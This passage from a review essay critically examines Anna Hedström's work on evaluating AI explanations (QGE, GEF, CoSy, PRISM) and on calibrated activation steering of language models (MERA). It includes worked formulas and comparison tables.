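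Their remedy, the Mean Resilience Rank, ranks the methods under every combination of settings and averages the ranks. On a scale where 0 is best, LRP got 0.29 across the four sets of images, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. Saliency came last even though it had ranked first on three of the four sets under the default settings. The ranks varied so much between combinations that LRP's lead over Kernel SHAP means very little.

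Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but researchers still have to choose which settings to average. Adding three more kinds of blur, for example, gives blur more weight. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a badly chosen list could make the problem worse. The ranks also depend on which methods are compared, and computing them takes a full run of the metric for every combination. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest a public database of standardised results, and *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) cites their study in arguing for standard metrics. I expect a shared standard to help more with cherry-picking than with validity.

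### Comparing an explanation with its reverse

It is also hard to judge an explanation from its score alone. A pixel-flipping score of 0.4 might be excellent for one image and ordinary for another, depending on what other explanations of the same prediction would score. Researchers often score a random explanation for comparison, but a single random explanation may be unusually good or bad, and averaging over many takes time.

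Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, use the reversed explanation instead. They give the highest score to the feature that had the lowest, the second highest to the one that had the second lowest, and so on. The Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is the difference between the two results,

$$\text{QGE} = \Psi(e) - \Psi(e^{inv}),$$

where Ψ is any metric for which higher is better. In the earlier three-input example, ranking A had a mean output of 1.25 and its reverse, ranking B, had 2.75. Lower is better there, so the subtraction runs the other way, and the gap is 2.75 − 1.25 = 1.5. A positive gap means better than average, and a negative one means worse.

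The same example shows why this works. The six possible rankings have mean outputs of 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2.25, 2.5 and 2.75, with an average of 2. The mean outputs of a ranking and its reverse always add up to 4, so the gap between them is twice the ranking's distance from the average. One extra measurement therefore gives the same information as scoring all six rankings. This holds for any model that adds up separate contributions from its features. In a real network the features interact, so the gap is an approximation.

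To test how good the approximation was, Eiras-Franco and colleagues took two small tabular datasets, with nine and ten variables, and scored every possible ranking of the variables for five inputs from each. Ten variables have 3,628,800 possible rankings. They checked how often the gap put two explanations in the same order as the original metric, and on the larger dataset it did for 85% of pairs. Matching that rate with random explanations required at least seven of them, each needing an extra run of the metric, whereas the gap needs only one extra run.

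That comparison favors QGE, because the random baseline changes the order of the explanations only when each one gets its own random draws. If a tester instead scored one set of random explanations for each input and subtracted their average from every result, the order could not change, and all the explanations being compared would share the computation. QGE is most useful to someone who has a single explanation and wants to know, with little computation, whether to look for a better one.

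On larger datasets, QGE preserved the order better than one random explanation did, but the improvement varied. On ImageNet, rank correlation improved by 0.11 to 0.15 when the explanations scored blocks of pixels, and by at most 0.04 when they scored single pixels. For Faithfulness Correlation, the unstable metric from the MetaQuantus experiments, it improved by about 0.01. On Fashion-MNIST, the reliability score of pixel-flipping rose from 0.58 with a random comparison to 0.80 with the reversed one, while the scores of two localisation metrics did not change.

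QGE inherits any flaws in the metric it uses. If blanking out pixels makes the network's output unreliable, this affects the scores of both the explanation and its reverse, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### Generalised Explanation Faithfulness

In their 2025 paper on geometric alignment, Hedström and colleagues described existing evaluation methods as "fragmented, difficult to calibrate, and lacking cohesive theoretical grounding", and proposed a single measure to replace many, called Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF). GEF assesses whether an explanation and its model stay aligned under perturbation. The more a perturbation distorts what the model computes, the more the explanation should change.

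Several older tests fit this scheme. Robustness metrics cover the case where neither should change much, and the parameter randomisation test covers the case where both should. Höhne's final report therefore presents GEF as a common theoretical framework for robustness, sensitivity and faithfulness.

The geometric part of GEF concerns how to measure the changes. Many tests assume that a perturbation of a given size has the same effect everywhere, or that the model is roughly linear. This is false even for a model as simple as *f* = *a*², where moving *a* from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1 and moving it from 10 to 11 changes it by 21. Neural networks distort their inputs in far more complicated ways, and explanation methods add some distortion of their own. Someone who uses the same measure of length everywhere may therefore mistake a large change for a small one. Differential geometry, the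 mathematics of curved spaces, provides measures of length that vary from place to place. GEF uses its principles to compare the model's distortion with the explanation's, without needing a threshold for what counts as a large change. A faster version, Fast-GEF, makes the calculation practical for larger problems.

Because GEF needs only a model, an explanation and a way to perturb them, Hedström and colleagues could apply it well beyond heatmaps. Their benchmarks cover text, images and tables, and four quite different kinds of explainer:

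- local linear approximators, which fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input
- global feature visualisation, which produces images showing what a part of the network responds to
- large language models, which receive information about another model's prediction and write an explanation of it
- sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as a combination of a few features from a large set, ideally with one meaning each

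Putting these on one scale is new and is GEF's main practical attraction, but a given score may not mean the same thing for a heatmap as for a paragraph of text.

In the 2023 MetaQuantus paper, Hedström and colleagues said they had no interest in developing another metric. GEF is hard to reconcile with that position because it is a new metric. The other work from these years fits better, since smooth and efficient MPRT repair an existing test and QGE adjusts the results of other metrics. The best defence of GEF is that it was meant to reduce the number of metrics in use, but that will happen only if other researchers adopt it.

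The problem of reliability also applies to GEF. According to the code's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the team ran its benchmarks with MetaQuantus. The evidence that GEF is reliable therefore comes from a framework by largely the same authors, and that framework can give a good score to a metric that is consistently wrong. GEF also could not detect the flaw in the method that assigns every score to the neighbouring feature. GEF compares amounts of change, and that method's explanations change by exactly as much as the gradient's whenever the model changes.

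Shanklin and colleagues also have a unifying scheme, which breaks each faithfulness criterion into three parts: which inputs it compares, how it assesses the model's response to each comparison, and how it combines the assessments into one number. The scheme covers only tests that leave the model fixed, so it excludes parameter randomisation. It makes the choices behind a criterion visible so that people can argue about them, whereas GEF aims to make choosing between separate tests unnecessary. If Shanklin and colleagues are right that some of the choices behind a criterion must depend on the purpose of the explanation, better geometry cannot settle them.

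No one seems to have tested GEF independently yet. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* gave the paper a Survey Certification, which recognises its treatment of the field but is not a replication of its results. GEF's code had seven stars when Ecosyste.ms catalogued it, compared with several hundred for Quantus. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) criticises a broader approach, judging explanations by how sensitive the model is to the inputs they mark as important.

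Researchers have also kept building separate measures for the explainers that GEF was supposed to cover. In *SFAL*, Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025) proposed scores for automatic descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports three other faithfulness measures for sparse autoencoders and a related technique. On one measure, the same explainer for the language model GPT-2 scored 0.975 on one collection of text and 0.735 on another.

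## From image classifiers to language models, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, Hedström also worked on explanations other than heatmaps, such as written labels for single neurons, and then on changing how language models behave. For some of this work, researchers do have at least some correct answers to check against.

### Labels for neurons

Some explanation methods describe in words the pictures that strongly activate a neuron in an image classifier, for example "coffee mug". CoSy (Concept Synthesis) tests such a label by using an image generator to create pictures of it. Laura Kopf led the work, Kirill Bykov was the senior author, and Hedström was the third of six authors.

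The tester gives the label to the generator, which produces 50 pictures. The tester runs these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network and records the neuron's activation for each. If the label is right, the generated pictures should activate the neuron more strongly than the photographs do.

CoSy has two scores. The AUC (area under the curve) looks at every pair of one control picture and one generated picture, and gives the share of pairs in which the generated one has the higher activation. A useless label gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The mean activation difference is

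$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0}{s_0},$$

where *ā*<sub>1</sub> and *ā*<sub>0</sub> are the average activations for generated and control pictures, and *s*<sub>0</sub> is the standard deviation for the control pictures. Suppose three control pictures give activations of 1, 2 and 3, and two generated ones give 2.5 and 4.5. The generated picture wins in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, and the MAD is (3.5 − 2)/1 = 1.5. If the 4.5 were 45, the AUC would stay the same but the MAD would jump to 21.75.

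Each neuron in a classifier's last layer stands for one class, so its correct label is known. Kopf and colleagues used 50 of these neurons in each of four networks to check their scores. The true labels got an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen labels got between 0.44 and 0.49. The check may not carry over to hidden neurons, the ones people want labels for, because their correct labels are unknown.

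They then compared three labelling methods on hidden neurons near the end of six networks. MILAN, which was trained on people's descriptions of image regions, writes free-form descriptions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to choose from a list of common English words and class names. INVERT chooses the class name that the neuron best separates from everything else. Each cell gives the AUC and then the MAD.

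| Network | Training pictures | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Objects | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet50 | Objects | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16 | Objects | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | Objects | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet161 | Scenes | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
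| ResNet50 | Scenes | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

INVERT has the highest AUC on four of the six networks, but it chooses its labels by maximising AUC, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour it. Kopf, Bykov and Höhne also helped to invent INVERT. CLIP-Dissect performs best by MAD on five networks.

MILAN's low scores are harder to interpret. It often gives labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are difficult for an image generator to depict. A low score may therefore result from a wrong label or from images that don't match the label. Pixel-flipping has a similar ambiguity, because a fall in the model's output may come from a missing feature or a strange image. Kopf and colleagues reply that a good label should be understandable to people anyway, but "white areas" is understandable and may be correct for some neurons.

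The wording of the generator's prompt also affects how realistic the images are. For objects, "realistic photo of a close up of" produced the pictures most like real photographs, while "photo of" worked better for scenes. Changing the generator's random seed hardly affected the AUC for six classes, but all six were concrete things such as beer bottles and hard discs. The labelling methods generally scored worse in earlier layers, where neurons tend to respond to simple patterns, and the generator may again be part of the reason.

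Later researchers have used CoSy as a benchmark, including for *LINE* (2026), a method for labelling neurons in vision models. Like CoSy, LINE generates pictures of concepts as part of its procedure, so its labels may suit image generators particularly well, which would raise its CoSy scores.

CoSy also does not check whether a label covers everything that activates a neuron. If a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, the label "dog" can get a high score. Hedström co-authored *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), a follow-up that addresses this for language models. PRISM collects 1,000 passages that strongly activate a neuron, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. The team then scored the descriptions with CoSy, using generated text in place of pictures.

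On neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an older method that gives only one. This comparison favors PRISM because it gets five attempts. When the team gave neurons descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five still reached 0.65. The average over all five of PRISM's own descriptions was also 0.65, barely above the older method's 0.64. On the three other models tested, this average was lower than the competing method's score. I think the average is the fairer measure, because if a neuron responds to five things, each description should do well by itself.

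### Tracing predictions to training examples

Other explanation methods identify the training examples that most influenced a prediction. Bareeva and colleagues, with Hedström as third author, built the Python toolkit quanda to evaluate these methods, as Quantus does for heatmaps.

Some of these methods estimate what would happen if a training example had been left out. A tester can check these estimates against a ground truth by removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the results. According to *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, a page in quanda's documentation, this takes too much computation for large experiments. Testing each of 50,000 training pictures separately would require 50,000 extra training runs. Researchers have therefore proposed tests that need less computation, which again raises the question of whether a substitute measures the right thing.

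### Steering a model away from errors

All of this work left the model itself unchanged. In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Salim Amoukou, Tom Bewley, Saumitra Mishra and Manuela Veloso instead tried to correct a language model's mistakes while it runs. They presented their method, Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. A disclaimer attributes the paper to JPMorgan Chase's AI research group, but does not give Hedström's position there or how long she stayed.

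Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations. A common way to find the vector is to average the activations for examples with some property, such as toxicity, and subtract the average for examples without it. The user then chooses a strength and usually uses the same one for every input. If the strength is too low, mistakes remain, and if it is too high, the model may get questions wrong that it would have answered correctly without steering.

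MERA sets the strength separately for each activation. For every layer, the team trains a probe, a small model that predicts from the activations *h* how wrong the answer will be. The error is one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the probe has weights *w*, one version of its prediction is *p̂*(*h*) = sigmoid(*w*·*h*), where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. MERA looks for the smallest vector *v* that brings the predicted error down to a threshold α:

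$$\min_v \|v\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{p}(h+v) \le \alpha.$$

The logit function undoes the sigmoid, so the condition becomes *w*·*h* + *w*·*v* ≤ logit(α). Any part of *v* at right angles to *w* would make the vector longer without changing *w*·*v*, so the smallest solution must be a multiple of *w*. Solving for that multiple gives

$$v = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\operatorname{logit}(\alpha) - w\cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w & \text{if } w\cdot h > \operatorname{logit}(\alpha), \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

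For example, let *w* = (3, 4), *w*·*h* = 2 and α = 0.5. The squared length of *w* is 25 and logit(0.5) is 0, so *v* is −2/25 = −0.08 times *w*, or (−0.24, −0.32). Adding *v* lowers the predicted error from 0.88 to 0.5. If *w*·*h* had been −1, the predicted error would already have been below 0.5, and MERA would have added nothing.

The main experiments used a simpler probe that predicts *w*·*h* directly, so α takes the place of logit(α) in the formula. (The paper also has a shortened formula for the strength, which takes the larger of zero and the fraction. The fraction is negative when steering is needed and positive when it isn't, so that version would steer in exactly the wrong cases.)

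"Abstention" here means leaving the activations unchanged, so the model still answers the question as it would have without MERA. This can happen for a single activation, when the predicted error is already low, or for a whole task, when no threshold improves the results enough.

### Calibration and its guarantee

The formula guarantees only that the predicted error falls. Activations that accompany mistakes may not cause them, so changing the activations may not prevent the mistakes. Hedström and colleagues therefore test the thresholds on real questions with known answers. There are no such answers for checking heatmap metrics.

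They set aside 210 or 250 labelled examples per task, try ten thresholds and measure how much each improves accuracy. A threshold qualifies only if the improvement exceeds a safety margin,

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where *K* is the number of thresholds, *N* the number of examples and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. MERA uses the qualifying threshold with the largest improvement, or leaves the model alone if none qualifies. With *K* = 10, *N* = 250 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.123, so accuracy has to rise by more than 12 percentage points.

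With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold improves average accuracy. This guarantee assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as later questions. Some correct answers may still become wrong. The guarantee does not cover other tasks, and Hedström and colleagues warn that steering for one task could harm the model's abilities elsewhere.

The margin is also too small. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, but steering can change the result on each question by −1, 0 or 1. For that wider range, the inequality gives a margin twice as large, about 25 points. The experiments seem to have used a looser rule than even the smaller margin. In one reported success, a model's accuracy on the test questions rose from 90% before steering to about 92% after, although the smaller margin would have required a rise of about 12 points,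 which is impossible from 90%.

### What MERA improved

The team tested small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with one to three billion parameters, each with and without training to follow instructions. The tasks were spotting spam, answering yes/no questions about financial headlines, judging the sentiment of financial texts, and answering high-school and professional exam questions. They read each model's answer in two ways, either from its probabilities at the end of the prompt or from the first valid answer in the text it generated.

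MERA raised accuracy in 24 of the 60 results, made no difference in 34 and lowered it very slightly in two. On the exam questions, it helped in only three of 24 cases. Steering at a fixed strength with a probe trained to classify answers was much riskier, reducing accuracy to zero in six cases. But on sentiment, it closed 87% of the gap to perfect accuracy for the instruction-trained Llama, while MERA made no difference.

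Probes trained on sparse-autoencoder features predicted errors no better than probes trained on the original activations, and they needed far more computation. These features are one of the types of explanation that GEF was built to evaluate.

MERA improved accuracy by more than 20 points in eleven cases when answers were read at the end of the prompt. The largest gains are less impressive when compared with the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer in each dataset.

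| Task | Models | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Three models | 11–36% | 89% | 86% |
| Yes/no questions | Five models | 33–45% | 66–69% | 68% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 12% | 55% | 55% |
| Sentiment | Qwen, instruction-trained | 7% | 72% | 55% |
| High-school exams | Llama, instruction-trained | 20% | 46% | 31% |

In nine of the eleven cases, the steered model scored within three points of what it would get by always giving the most common answer. Steering may only have replaced one habitual answer with another, though the scores don't prove this. The last two rows are better evidence that MERA can do more. Hedström and colleagues ask whether a metric that treats rare answers more fairly would be a better basis for calibration.

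### A later comparison on toxic text

These tests all had a fixed set of answers, and MERA's performance on open-ended text was left for later work. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, first posted December 2025, revised July 2026) provides some evidence on this. Its method, DSAS, trains a classifier to estimate how much each activation resembles those from toxic text, and scales the strength of an existing steering method to match.

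They had three models continue prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. For each steering method, they chose the setting that reduced toxicity the most without doing much damage to the model's fluency or exam results.

| Method | Toxicity, Qwen 1.5B | Toxicity, Gemma 2B | Toxicity, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
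| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

ITI pushes activations along a classifier's direction, as MERA does, but with a fixed strength. MERA beat ITI on all three models, which supports adapting the strength. However, CAA, which adds the difference between two averages at a fixed strength, did about as well as MERA. Across a wider range of settings, MERA did worse than the methods that used DSAS, except in one comparison on Gemma, where it matched ITI with DSAS.

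A possible reason, according to Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, is that MERA uses only examples of unwanted and wanted behaviour, while DSAS can also use a separate set of ordinary inputs that steering should leave alone. This matters when the wanted behaviour is narrow, such as refusing a request, because ordinary inputs look nothing like refusals.

The inventors of the rival method ran the comparison, which tests only part of MERA. They trained the steering methods on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, while MERA's original probes had about 3,000 examples per task. They also varied the threshold by hand, so the results provide little evidence about MERA's calibration or its guarantee.

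### ETH Zürich

Hedström's profile, as of June 2026, lists her as a postdoctoral fellow at ETH Zürich with the computer scientists Menna El-Assady and Andreas Krause, working on the interpretability and alignment of language models. Alignment means making models behave as people intend. This fits the MERA paper, in which she and her co-authors planned to try the method next on toxicity, harmful content and refusals.

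Searches found no ETH page confirming her postdoctoral post, no title or date for her dissertation, and no 2026 paper by her. Such a post normally requires a finished doctorate, so she has probably completed hers, but ATB still lists her as a "Doktorand" (doctoral student), with publications up to 2025.
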